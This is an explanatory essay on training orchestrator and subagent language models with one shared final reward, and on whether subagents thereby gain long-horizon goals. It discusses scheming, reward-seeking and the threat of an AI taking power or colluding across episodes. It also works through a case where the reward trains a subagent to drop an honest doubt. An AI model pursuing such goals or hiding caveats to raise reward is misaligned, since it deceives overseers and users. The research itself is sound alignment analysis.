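# Whether a short-lived subagent trained on the orchestrator's final reward acquires the orchestrator's horizon

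## How orchestrators and subagents are trained on one final reward

In some AI systems, a language model called the orchestrator splits a task into parts, hands them to subagents, and assembles what they send back. The subagents are other copies of a model that the orchestrator starts, and most of them run for a few turns, report and end. Some developers train both the orchestrator and its subagents on a single score for the finished task, so a subagent's training depends on events that happen after it has stopped. It is an open question whether this training leaves the subagent aiming only at its own report or leads it to aim at results as distant as those the orchestrator works towards.

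### What a subagent is

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each next token depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, which is the text available to it. A context has a maximum length, and a model that searches the web fills it quickly, mostly with pages that turn out to be irrelevant. A common reason for using subagents is to keep those pages out of the orchestrator's context.

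*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, describes a commercial product of this kind. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches the web in its own context and returns its findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to start more. In one of Anthropic's tests, the task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searching step by step failed to find the answer, but the multi-agent system found it by dividing up the work.

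Very little passes between an orchestrator and its subagents. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts with its own instructions, its tools and a prompt from the orchestrator, but none of the orchestrator's conversation. It sends back only its final message, and usually does nothing after that. However, a "fork" starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, and a developer can resume a subagent that has stopped.

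### Reinforcement learning in four steps

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting its weights according to how well it does. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. Both systems described below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

The model first writes several answers to the same question (64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments). A grader then scores each answer. Next, the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

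$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's advantage. Finally, the program assigns that advantage to every token in the answer and updates the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in the context where they occurred, and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update.

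Suppose a right final answer is graded 1 and a wrong one 0, as throughout *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026). The model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. The average grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token in the two right answers gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. If all eight had been right, every advantage would be zero, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that such a question contributes nothing to the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that what matters here is how an answer scores relative to the others from the same prompt, rather than its absolute score.

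Training on one final reward reinforces every step of a successful rollout equally, so a lucky guess in the first line of a right answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. To the extent that this works, it works because training compares a great many rollouts, and a habit that tends to occur in the better ones is reinforced more often than it is discouraged. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve to be reinforced.

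In this procedure, the training program uses the reward to change the model's weights once the text is complete, and the model does not read the reward itself. Later copies of the model run on the changed weights.

### A founding date and a final grade

Suppose a user asks which of two companies was older when it opened its first office abroad. The orchestrator starts a subagent to find the first company's founding date. The subagent searches for four turns, where a turn is one stretch of the model's output plus the result of its tool call. It runs a query, opens the company's own history page, finds a business directory that gives a different year, and checks a third source. Then it reports a year and ends.

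The orchestrator goes on for twenty more turns. It has to find out when the second company was founded and when each office opened, and then subtract the dates. At the end it names a company. A grader compares the name with a stored answer and marks it right or wrong, and this mark is the final reward.

In training, the model attempts the example question eight times. Each rollout has its own orchestrator and founding-date subagent, and the subagent's searches differ slightly between rollouts. Two rollouts end in the right answer. Under shared credit, every instance in a rollout gets the same signal derived from the final reward. The subagent's tokens therefore get +1.73 in those two rollouts and −0.58 in the other six, even though the subagent may have reported the correct date in all eight.

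### MATPO

*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, October 2025) presents MATPO, a method that trains systems this way. A single 14-billion-parameter network, Qwen3-14B-base, plays both the "planner" (the orchestrator) and the "worker" (a subagent). Only the instructions at the top of the context determine which role it plays. The planner can only delegate and answer, while the worker can search the web and read pages.

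Mo and colleagues had to decide what a worker's tokens should be trained on, since nobody has an answer key for the subtasks that a planner makes up as it goes. Their solution follows from the objective itself. They want to maximise the expected reward of the whole rollout, and the probability of a whole rollout is a product of the probabilities of the planner's actions, the workers' actions and the tools' responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The tools' responses do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient, which leaves

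$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(\tau)\Big(\sum_{\text{planner}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) + \sum_{\text{workers}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the rollout, $r(\tau)$ its final reward, and $\pi_\theta(a)$ the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$. The same $r(\tau)$ multiplies both sums. A worker's search query counts on the same terms as the planner's closing sentence, because a change to either one changes the chance of a right final answer.

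In the implementation, the program compares each planner rollout with the others for the same question to compute its advantage, then assigns that same advantage to all the workers the planner started. The reward is 0.9 times the correctness of the final answer plus 0.1 times a format score for well-formed tool calls. Half of the format score comes from the planner's calls and half from the workers' calls, averaged over all the workers. A worker's own behavior can therefore directly change the reward by at most 0.05, and the planner and all its workers share the effect of that change.

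A rollout with a right answer scores at least 0.9 and one with a wrong answer at most 0.1, so when a group contains both, correctness accounts for most of the difference in scores. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, only the format scores differ. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then makes those differences about as large as the ones between right and wrong answers in a mixed group. On such questions, the workers are in effect learning to use tools in the right format.

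After training on multi-step factual questions, the system scored 42.60% on GAIA-text, 33.00% on WebWalkerQA and 63.64% on FRAMES, three tests of finding information. A single agent trained with GRPO scored 32.16%, 30.14% and 56.22%. These results show that the arrangement as a whole is useful, but they don't isolate the effect of shared credit, because the two systems also differ in how they divide the work and manage their contexts.

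MATPO is designed so that its workers know what their work is for, which bears on what a subagent could come to aim at. Their instructions repeat the user's original question, and when they write their final report, they are given the main task and asked to include a section on how their findings contribute to it. Mo and colleagues found that repeating the question improved performance substantially. In the running example, a MATPO worker would know that the founding date is needed to compare two companies.

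### WideSeek-R1

Four months later, *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., February 2026) applied shared credit to a system with many subagents at once. Each task is to produce a large table, such as one listing all the national parks of New Zealand with their areas and founding years. Again one network serves as both lead agent and subagent, this time the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The lead agent can start up to ten subagents per turn, and each subagent can run for up to twenty turns. A subagent's context holds its instructions, its subtask and its own work. Unlike a MATPO worker, a subagent sees the user's question only if the lead agent passes it on.

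The base reward is the item F1 score, which measures how well the submitted table's cells match the correct table's. A valid table format adds 0.1, and using the page-reading tool at least once adds 0.05. Excessive length subtracts up to 0.1, and an invalid format sets the whole reward to zero. The program normalises this reward within the group of rollouts and assigns the resulting advantage to "all agents and all tokens in the same multi-agent rollout".

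The training objective averages over each agent's tokens and then over the agents, so in a rollout with one lead agent and one subagent, each agent gets half the total weight, however much it wrote. A token in a subagent's short search therefore counts more than a token in the lead agent's long orchestration, even though both have the same advantage.

The second is a filter on which text enters training. When the final answer has a valid format, the program leaves out any subagent that overran its limits, so that a failed search is not rewarded for a success it didn't contribute to. When the format is invalid, the program includes the lead agent's last turn, turns stuck in repetition, and trajectories that overran their limits. It does not include a subagent that neither repeated itself nor overran its limits. Subagents therefore share credit for the final answer, with a coarse check on their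 own length and repetition but not on whether their findings were true.

The trained system reached an item F1 score of 40.0% on the WideSearch benchmark, against 28.1% for a single-agent version trained on the same data. Xu and colleagues also tested the trained network in one role at a time, with the untrained network in the other. Using it only for the subagents raised item F1 about as much as using it only for the lead agent, and raised the score for complete rows by more. Training on the final reward evidently made the subagents better at their work, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training on the subagents' own tokens, because the same weights were also trained on the lead agent's tokens.

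Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when a rollout fails, the shared reward does not show whether the plan or the search was bad. They accepted this drawback because they feared that dividing credit more elaborately would invite reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

### How common this is

These are research systems, and products with subagents may not all work the same way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026 and sorts its rewards into eight families, one of which is the shared final reward. Other designs, such as the one in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), give each subagent a subtask reward, which scores its own piece of work. Zhang found no public statement on whether Anthropic and OpenAI train the agents in their coding products, Claude Code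 and Codex, to work together.

The distances so far are also shorter than in the running example. After training, WideSeek-R1's lead agent averages 3.8 turns and its subagents average 6.2, although dozens of turns by other subagents can fall between one subagent's report and the final grade. Zhang puts most academic systems at 10 to 100 steps per rollout. The largest publicly reported trained orchestrator, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, reaches 1,500 steps and uses up to 100 subagents.

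### Trained on what comes after

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which trains only the orchestrator, describes the final reward as arriving after several subagents have each started, worked, often for dozens of steps, and ended. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 use that late reward to train the subagents too. The founding-date subagent therefore stops twenty turns before the reward that makes its searches more or less likely.

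*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) models a task as one episode that begins with the question and ends when the orchestrator stops and receives the task reward. A worker's output is an intermediate step in that episode, so it gets credit from the final result, as a move in the middle of a chess game does. This seems puzzling only when the subagent is viewed as an agent in its own right, with a beginning, a small job and an end. That agent never learns the outcome and doesn't benefit from the update. The update changes the weights, so the next subagent to search for a founding date runs on weights shaped by earlier final rewards.

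This subagent runs for four turns but is trained on what happens twenty turns after it ends. People care whether it learns to plan that far ahead because short-running AI workers are often thought to have no stake in later events, and so seem unlikely to make long-range plans.

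## What it means for a subagent to have a horizon

Calling the founding-date subagent short-sighted could mean that it stops after four turns, that it plans only as far as its next search, or that its goals don't include what happens to its report. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

### Five spans of time

Run length is how long a subagent acts before it ends. In the running example it is four turns, which anyone can count in the log.

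The training horizon is the latest consequence of an action that can causally affect the update to that action. Under GRPO, the update to the subagent's searches depends on the grades of all eight rollouts, but those searches affect only the grade of the subagent's own rollout. Its training horizon therefore ends at that grade, even if a slower rollout is graded an hour later.

The goal horizon is the latest outcome that the trained model itself aims at. "Aims at" is hard to define for a language model, but a workable test is whether the model's behavior shifts, as circumstances change, towards whatever would bring the outcome about. Suppose the subagent finds that the company opened in 1911 and reincorporated under a new name in 1924. If it aims only at a report that looks complete, it can give one year and stop. If it aims at a right final answer, it has a reason to give both years and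 warn that the choice might change the comparison. A single warning would be weak evidence of that aim, since a subagent might add such warnings out of habit. The evidence would be stronger if the warnings disappeared whenever the orchestrator's prompt made clear that the choice of year couldn't matter.

Two other spans are easy to confuse with these. A subagent's causal reach extends to the latest outcome that would have been different if it had acted differently. Its planning horizon extends to the latest outcome it considers when deciding what to do.

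All five can differ in a single case. Suppose a journalist asks a trained system the question about the two companies and prints the answer, and the subagent has learned to aim to satisfy the orchestrator, so that the orchestrator accepts its report without sending another subagent to check.

| Span | Where it ends for the founding-date subagent |
|---|---|
| Planning horizon | The result of the next search |
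| Run length | The end of its fourth turn |
| Goal horizon | The orchestrator's next turn, when it accepts the report or rejects it |
| Training horizon | The final grade, twenty turns after the subagent ended (in the rollouts that trained it) |
| Causal reach | A correction that the newspaper prints two years later |

Long-lasting effects are very weak evidence that a subagent has long-term goals. A wrong year in print can mislead people for decades, even though nobody intended it to. Long-range reasoning is also weak evidence, since a model that forecasts sea levels for 2100 has to think about 2100 but may aim only to produce a forecast that scores well.

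The opposite mistake is to infer that a model's goal is short-term because its reasoning doesn't mention distant outcomes. A model can serve a distant outcome through habits learned in training, without thinking about the outcome each time. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen makes this point about one kind of reward-seeker (a model that aims at the reward itself). Such a model can cache most of its reasoning about how actions lead to reward, and only has to behave as though it wanted the reward. A founding-date subagent that never mentions the final answer in its reasoning could therefore still have a goal that extends to it.

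### The episode designers choose and the episode the updates fix

In reinforcement learning, people usually describe a model's horizon in terms of an "episode", but they use the word for both run length and training horizon. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of the word.

The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode and reward at its end, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation with a user for a chatbot. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for failing to optimise. Its length depends on what the training updates respond to, so designers can't set it just by calling something an episode. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized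 episode could be at most six months long, because no update could have responded to anything an action caused after training ended, and it could be much shorter.

Designers often have good reasons to expect the two to coincide. They give the reward at the end of the intuitive episode, the environment resets before the next one, and actions in one have no obvious way to affect another. But the two can differ. As Carlsmith understands it, even if we call the prediction of a single token an episode, training still pushes a language model to think further ahead, because the standard architecture gives it an incentive to do some of its computation for the benefit of later tokens. He also describes a game in which an agent can take a reward of 1 today or give a reward of 10 to tomorrow's agent. Calling each day an episode doesn't settle whether training will produce an agent that gives, and in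 experiments by Krueger and colleagues the result depended on the learning algorithm.

A subagent's run is a natural choice of intuitive episode because it has a fresh context, its own job and a last message. Under shared credit, though, the usual reasons for trusting that choice are missing. The reward arrives only after the subagent ends, nothing resets when it ends, and its report goes straight into the context of the instance that will produce the graded answer. Carlsmith worries that readers will confuse intuitive episodes with incentivized ones and take "inappropriate comfort" from short episodes, and they could easily make that mistake with subagents.

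### Ten minutes of gold coins

Even a correctly measured training horizon doesn't determine which goal a model learns. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The updates depend on how many coins it has when the ten minutes end, and not on anything later. The model might learn the goal "maximise gold coins in the next ten minutes", or it might learn "maximise gold coins over all time", which could lead to much the same behavior during those ten minutes and so earn much the same reward. Even if the longer-term goal did slightly worse, it might survive, because training doesn't remove every imperfection.

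Carlsmith calls the longer goal a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about outcomes after the training horizon. He draws an analogy to biological evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years. Some people still try to influence what happens that far ahead.

It is less clear whether training "incentivizes" the goal about all time. Suppose that this goal and the ten-minute goal earn the same reward, and training produces the goal about all time because it is simpler to represent. Carlsmith allows that one could say training selected it, but he denies that training directly pressured the model towards it, because a model with the ten-minute goal could have ignored everything after the tenth minute and earned the same reward.

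A model can sometimes get more reward by pursuing the longer goal. If that goal is simpler, for example, it might leave the model more capacity for finding coins. Or a company might want a model that pursues long-term profit, and reward it today for actions that seem likely to produce that profit. The model could learn to pursue today's reward, but if the company's oversight is good enough, the policy with the highest reward might be to actually pursue long-term profit. Carlsmith concedes that in this case it is natural to say training directly pressures the model towards the longer goal. He still classes the goal as beyond-episode, because the profits arrive too late to affect any update.

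One test is based on what training pushes the model to care about, and the other on which events can causally affect the update. The two usually agree, and where they don't, Carlsmith favors the causal test. The training horizon is defined by the causal test alone, which makes it easier to measure but less informative about goals.

### An overseer who predicts

The company in that example rewards its model for results that the company expects but hasn't yet seen. Carlsmith works through a cleaner version. In the ordinary case, a model acts at time 1, the action leads to some number of coins at time 5, and the training program applies an update based on that number at time 6. In the other case, a human overseer is extremely good at forecasting. The model acts at time 1, the overseer predicts at time 2 how many coins there will be at time 5, and the program applies an update based on that prediction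 at time 3.

Carlsmith chooses to count only consequences that have happened and then affected the update, not predicted ones, as part of the incentivized episode. If the prediction is perfect, the two updates can be identical, so one could argue that the episode should extend to time 5 in both cases, even though the second update comes before then. He warns that prediction is one way developers could train a model to optimise over long periods while using fairly short incentivized episodes.

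This matters for anyone who hopes to keep subagents short-sighted by replacing the final reward with a subtask reward. Suppose a developer has a second model read the founding-date report as soon as it arrives and score how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. The program can then update the subagent without waiting for the orchestrator's next twenty turns, and the training horizon ends at the second model's score. But if that model forecasts the final grade well, the subagent's updates will closely resemble those under shared credit. In both systems, a subagent would gain by preparing for what the orchestrator will do with its report.

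The resemblance weakens as the forecasts get worse. A report might then earn a high score because it looks useful to the orchestrator when it isn't, an error that might show up in the real final grade.

### Actions that share a reward

Mallen of Redwood Research defines an episode by actions instead of time, as the "set of actions that share reward with the current action". A transcript, the text that one instance reads and writes, may contain more than one episode. For example, a developer might train a model to check its own work for mistakes or to confess that it cheated, and reward these statements separately from the work. The statements then belong to a different episode from the work they describe. An episode can also span many transcripts if the work in them jointly determines one reward.

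The definition is easiest to apply when there is just one reward. In basic forms of reinforcement learning, the update to an action depends on the action's return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward $R$ comes at the last step $T$, the return of an action at step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$. Without a discount ($\gamma = 1$), the return is $R$ for every action in the rollout, whether the orchestrator took it on the first turn or a subagent took it on the ninth.

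A discount would make a grade count for less the later it arrived, even within the training horizon. At $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn, a grade that arrives twenty turns after an action would count for about 12% of its full value. MATPO and WideSeek-R1 apply no such discount, since all the instances in a rollout get the same advantage regardless of when they ran.

Mallen asks how big an episode is because its size affects whether an AI that wants reward on that episode could get it by taking power from humans. The AI would need either enough actions within the episode or collusion with instances in other episodes. Mallen considers such collusion a serious concern. An AI that gets its reward after building one training environment probably wouldn't have time to take power, but one that treated its whole deployment as a single episode might. Redwood Research therefore asks how long the AI thinks its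 episode is, which can differ from how long the episode was in training. A WideSeek-R1 subagent may see only its own subtask, so it could easily take its own run to be the whole episode. A MATPO worker sees the user's original question, so it is better placed to work out that something comes after its run.

### The final grade falls inside the subagent's episode

Carlsmith's causal test is whether one of the subagent's searches can affect the final grade and, through it, the update for that search. Under shared credit, it can. The search affects which year the subagent reports, the year affects which company the orchestrator names, and the name determines the grade, which affects the update for the search. The test is met if a different search could have led to a different grade, even though in many rollouts it would not have, for instance because the subagent would have found the right year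 whichever query it tried first.

When the final table has an invalid format, WideSeek-R1 leaves most subagents' text out of training. Even with this filter, the final table determines whether those subagents get an update, so their training still depends on something that happened after they ended.

Mallen's definition gives the same result in fewer steps. The orchestrator and its subagents wrote separate transcripts, but their actions share one reward, so those actions form one episode. The grade at the end of the episode applies to each subagent as much as to the orchestrator.

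The two definitions agree on this case but measure different things. WideSeek-R1's lead agent can start ten subagents in the same turn. All ten share a reward, so each subagent's episode, in Mallen's sense, includes the searches of the other nine. Those searches aren't consequences of anything that subagent did, so they don't extend its training horizon.

The definitions can also give different results when each subagent has its own reward, which a designer might overlook. Suppose that a developer rewards each subagent according to how much worse the final answer would have been without its report. No other instance shares this reward, so the founding-date subagent's episode in Mallen's sense shrinks to its own four turns. Its training horizon stays the same, because the program still can't calculate the reward until it has the final answer. A private reward shortens the training horizon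 only if the program computes it from something that happens earlier.

### An objection to the incentivized episode

A commenter on Carlsmith's post about the two kinds of episode argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith introduced it as a unit of time such that "by definition" training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about anything later. The commenter replies that the only thing we know by definition is that consequences that come after training ends can't affect the training.

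To show the problem, the commenter imagines a developer who tries to make a model care about what happens after some arbitrary time. The developer rewards whatever behavior best indicates such caring or, given excellent tools for reading the network's internals, rewards the patterns that constitute it. The update can happen before any of the later events do. On Carlsmith's definition, then, this training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about those events, even though making it care is the training's only purpose.

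The example is contrived, as the commenter says, but the same effect could occur without anyone designing it. The commenter writes, "What matters is the robustness of correlations, not directness", and gives the analogy that anyone who keeps $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they are adjusting. Suppose networks that care about giving a right final answer nearly always care about the user's later success too, because the two go together in the text they first learned from. Updates that strengthen the first concern would then strengthen the second, although the user's later success never affects an update.

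The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode" instead. Events in the episode provide the incentives. They probably encourage a model to care about the episode, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they encourage only this.

The comment mainly disputes a later step in *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith says there that the most salient reason to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise naturally is that, by definition, the updates don't directly pressure a model to have them. The commenter calls this false as a general claim but is unsure how often there would be active pressure towards such goals. If such pressure is possible but rare, the rest of Carlsmith's argument may change little. No one has replied to the comment under the post.

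The objection seems right about the inference, because knowing which events affect an update isn't enough to know which goals the update will favour. Carlsmith had nearly conceded this in his example of the company that trains for long-term profit. He had also admitted that a precise definition might be tricky, and asked others to attempt one.

Whether events at a given time can change the update to an earlier action is still a fact about the training program, and one can usually establish it by reading the code. Carlsmith himself expects that close study of a training process could in theory reveal many, if not all, of its incentives, though he also wants experiments. A subagent's habit can lower the final grade if it tends to spoil the final answer, but any harm it does only after grading can't affect the grade unless the grader foresaw it. These facts about feedback don't determine which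 of the goals that get good feedback a network will end up with.

The objection applies to both the hopeful and the fearful readings of subagents. A short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short goal horizon, nor does a training horizon that extends to the final grade guarantee that the subagent cares about that grade.

### Two questions in place of one

Whether a short-lived subagent acquires the orchestrator's horizon is therefore two questions. The first is whether the subagent's training horizon extends to the final grade. Under shared credit it does, and the orchestrator's training horizon ends at the same grade, so in this sense the subagent has the orchestrator's horizon from the first update. Under a subtask reward, it depends on what the program waits for before computing the reward.

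Defining the episode cannot settle whether the subagent's goal horizon matches its training horizon. The subagent might come to aim only at an accurate report and be indifferent to everything after its last message, even though the reward it is trained on comes twenty turns later. It might aim at a right final answer. Or it might acquire a goal that extends past the grade, such as collecting coins over all time. The orchestrator's own goal horizon is no better known, and in MATPO and WideSeek-R1 the same network plays both roles. Which goal the subagent acquires depends largely on how often a subagent that cares about the final answer would act differently from one that cares only about its report, and on whether the final reward favours either of them when they do.

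## What the final reward reinforces in a subagent

Under shared credit, training pushes a subagent towards the action that leads to the highest final reward on average, given what the subagent can see and how the orchestrator uses its report. This follows from a few lines of calculus and holds even if the subagent doesn't know what its report is for.

### The gradient for one choice

Let $o$ be everything in the subagent's context when it takes an action $a$, and let $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ be the probability that the network gives to that action. An action can be a single token or a whole report, because the probability of a report is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The final reward, $R$, is the only reward.

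The objective is the same as MATPO's, the average of $R$ over all possible rollouts $\tau$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

The weights affect only the probabilities $p_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is based on this step. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that GRPO is closely related to REINFORCE. The right-hand side is useful because a training program can estimate it by running rollouts and grading them, without knowing how the web pages or the search engine work.

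As in the MATPO derivation, $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ breaks up into a sum with one term for each choice the model made. The subagent's choice contributes $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)]$. Now sort the rollouts by what the subagent saw and what it did. Within each pile, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the same every time, so only the average of $R$ in that pile matters:

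$$\sum_o P(o) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a]$$

The reward enters this expression only through $\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a]$. This expectation averages over everything the subagent can't observe and everything that happens after it ends, such as which question the user asked, what the other subagents found, and whether the orchestrator accepts the report.

A network computes a number called a logit for each possible action and converts the logits into probabilities. Within one context, the gradient on the logit $z_a$ is

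$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a \mid o)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid o]\big)$$

An action becomes more likely if it leads to a better final reward than the subagent's average in that context. As the worse actions get rarer the average rises, until only the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a]$ is still above it. (This assumes that the logits in each context can move freely. In a real network the same weights produce the logits in every context, so an update made for one also disturbs others.)

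An excellent search still gets a negative update when the orchestrator's plan was hopeless, but this adds noise, not bias. The program samples $a$ from probabilities that depend only on $o$, so among rollouts where the subagent saw the same $o$, the plan is equally likely to have been hopeless whichever action the subagent took. Training therefore works like a randomised experiment on each of the subagent's choices, with the final grade as the outcome.

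### Two reports on one founding date

Suppose the founding-date subagent has good evidence for 1911, but one business directory gives 1924. It can write either of two reports. Report A gives 1911, describes the conflict and explains why the directory might be right. Report B gives 1911 and doesn't mention the conflict.

A grader who scores the subtask alone gives Report A 0.9 and Report B 0.6. But the caveats in Report A lead the orchestrator to check the date again, which uses up its budget of turns, so it often has to guess when the companies opened their offices abroad. The whole task succeeds 50% of the time after Report A and 60% of the time after Report B.

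If the subagent starts out writing each report half the time, the gradient on Report B's logit is $0.5 \times 0.5$ times the difference between the two rewards:

| Reward used in training | Report A | Report B | Gradient on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.025 |
| Subtask reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.075 |

One step along the exact gradient, with a step size of 1, would raise the probability of Report B from 50% to about 51.2% under the final reward and lower it to about 46.3% under the subtask reward.

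So in this case the final reward trains the subagent to leave out an honest doubt. The fault is in the orchestrator, which overreacts to caveats, and not in Report A. But the gradient is the same whether a report raises the final reward by being better or by suiting a weakness in the orchestrator.

We could just as easily pick numbers that give the opposite result. If wrong years ruined more answers than extra checks did, the final reward would favour Report A, and a subtask grader that rewards crisp reports might favour Report B. The example shows only that the two rewards can favour different reports. It also requires no foresight from the subagent, which could learn to write Report B without representing the orchestrator's budget.

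### What group normalisation and discounting change

The two steps in GRPO's advantage, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, have different effects on the subagent.

Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the sampled action doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one and so their derivatives sum to zero. The group mean does depend slightly on the sampled action, since it includes that rollout's own reward. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. In groups of eight, the push towards Report B shrinks from 0.025 to about 0.022.

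Davis and Recht show that when answers are graded right or wrong and groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation makes the program maximise a multiple of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each question, instead of the success rate $p$. For a single question, the same action still wins, because the arcsine rises with $p$, but the size of the push changes. With an average success rate of 55%, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the push towards Report B roughly doubles.

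Davis and Recht say that the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions. This is always the case for a subagent that doesn't see the user's question, since the same request for a founding date can come from many different questions. Suppose half of these requests come from an easy question that the system gets right 95% of the time, and half from a harder one that it gets right 50% of the time. Suppose also that one of the subagent's habits raises success on the harder question by 3 percentage points and lowers it on the easy one by 2. The plain final reward favours the habit. But the standard deviations are about 0.5 for the harder question and 0.22 for the easy one, so after division the gain is worth 0.06 and the loss 0.09, and training discourages the habit. In a subagent, GRPO therefore comes closer to favouring the action with the highest average of $R$ after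 each $R$ is divided by the spread of grades on its question.

A discount adds pressure to write reports that let the orchestrator finish sooner. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, multiplies a reward that arrives at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and gives every earlier action the same reduced amount. If the grade comes equally late after either report, the discount makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction. But the check that follows Report A might delay the grade. Suppose the grade comes 20 turns after Report B and 30 turns after Report A, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per turn. Counting from the report, Report B is then worth $0.6 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.49$ and Report A is worth $0.5 \times 0.99^{30} \approx 0.37$. Even if Report A led to success 62% of the time instead of 50%, it would be worth only 0.46, still less than Report B.

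### Two hundred rollouts of each kind

The gradients above are averages over infinitely many rollouts. A real training run has far fewer, and pass-or-fail grades are noisy. If $n$ rollouts contain each report, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The true difference of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero when $n$ is about 200, which requires 400 rollouts, or fifty groups of eight. The subtask reward is much easier to learn from. If it were also pass/fail, with pass rates of 90% and 60%, about 15 reports of each kind would be enough.

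Training doesn't require this kind of certainty. Each batch moves the weights a little, often in the wrong direction, but a small, consistent effect can still add up over thousands of updates. However, the number of rollouts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a choice that changes the success rate by 0.01 takes about 20,000 rollouts with that choice and 20,000 without it. Zhang argues informally that the problem gets worse in longer rollouts, because more decisions share one reward and each one's contribution is harder to identify.

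Larger groups are an imperfect remedy too, because a fixed number of rollouts then covers fewer questions. Gong and colleagues derive the group size that minimises the error in the gradient as $1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between questions and $c_3$ measures the noise within a question. They find that the best size varies between datasets and during training.

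The subagent also has to try both reports. If it wrote Report B only 1% of the time, the factor of 0.25 would drop to about 0.01 and the push would be 25 times weaker. If it never wrote Report B, there would be no push. So in practice, the final reward probably shapes a subagent mainly through choices that come up often, that it already makes in more than one way, and that substantially affect the outcome.

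### When the orchestrator is learning too

The expected final reward $\mathbb{E}[R \mid o, a]$ depends on how the orchestrator behaves after the subagent ends, and under shared credit the orchestrator is also changing. Peshkin and colleagues studied agents that all receive the same payoff but see different things. They proved that if each agent follows the gradient for its own policy, the updates are identical to those of a central learner updating all the policies together. This is because each agent's action probabilities depend only on its own parameters, so the logarithm of the joint probability is a sum with one term per agent. Each agent can compute its update without knowing what the others did, but all of them have to learn at the same time. In MATPO and WideSeek-R1, the roles share weights, so their contributions to the gradient are added together.

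Following the joint gradient doesn't guarantee the best joint behavior. In one of Peshkin and colleagues' test games, an agent can take a safe branch with a reward of 5, or a risky branch where it and its partner get 10 if they pick the same action and -10 if they don't. While the partner picks at random, the risky branch has an average reward of zero, so the agent learns to play safe. Once it always plays safe, the partner's choice doesn't affect the reward, so the partner isn't trained to be predictable. The learners typically moved towards this outcome at first, but they escaped it in all ten runs because their policies always gave every action a nonzero probability.

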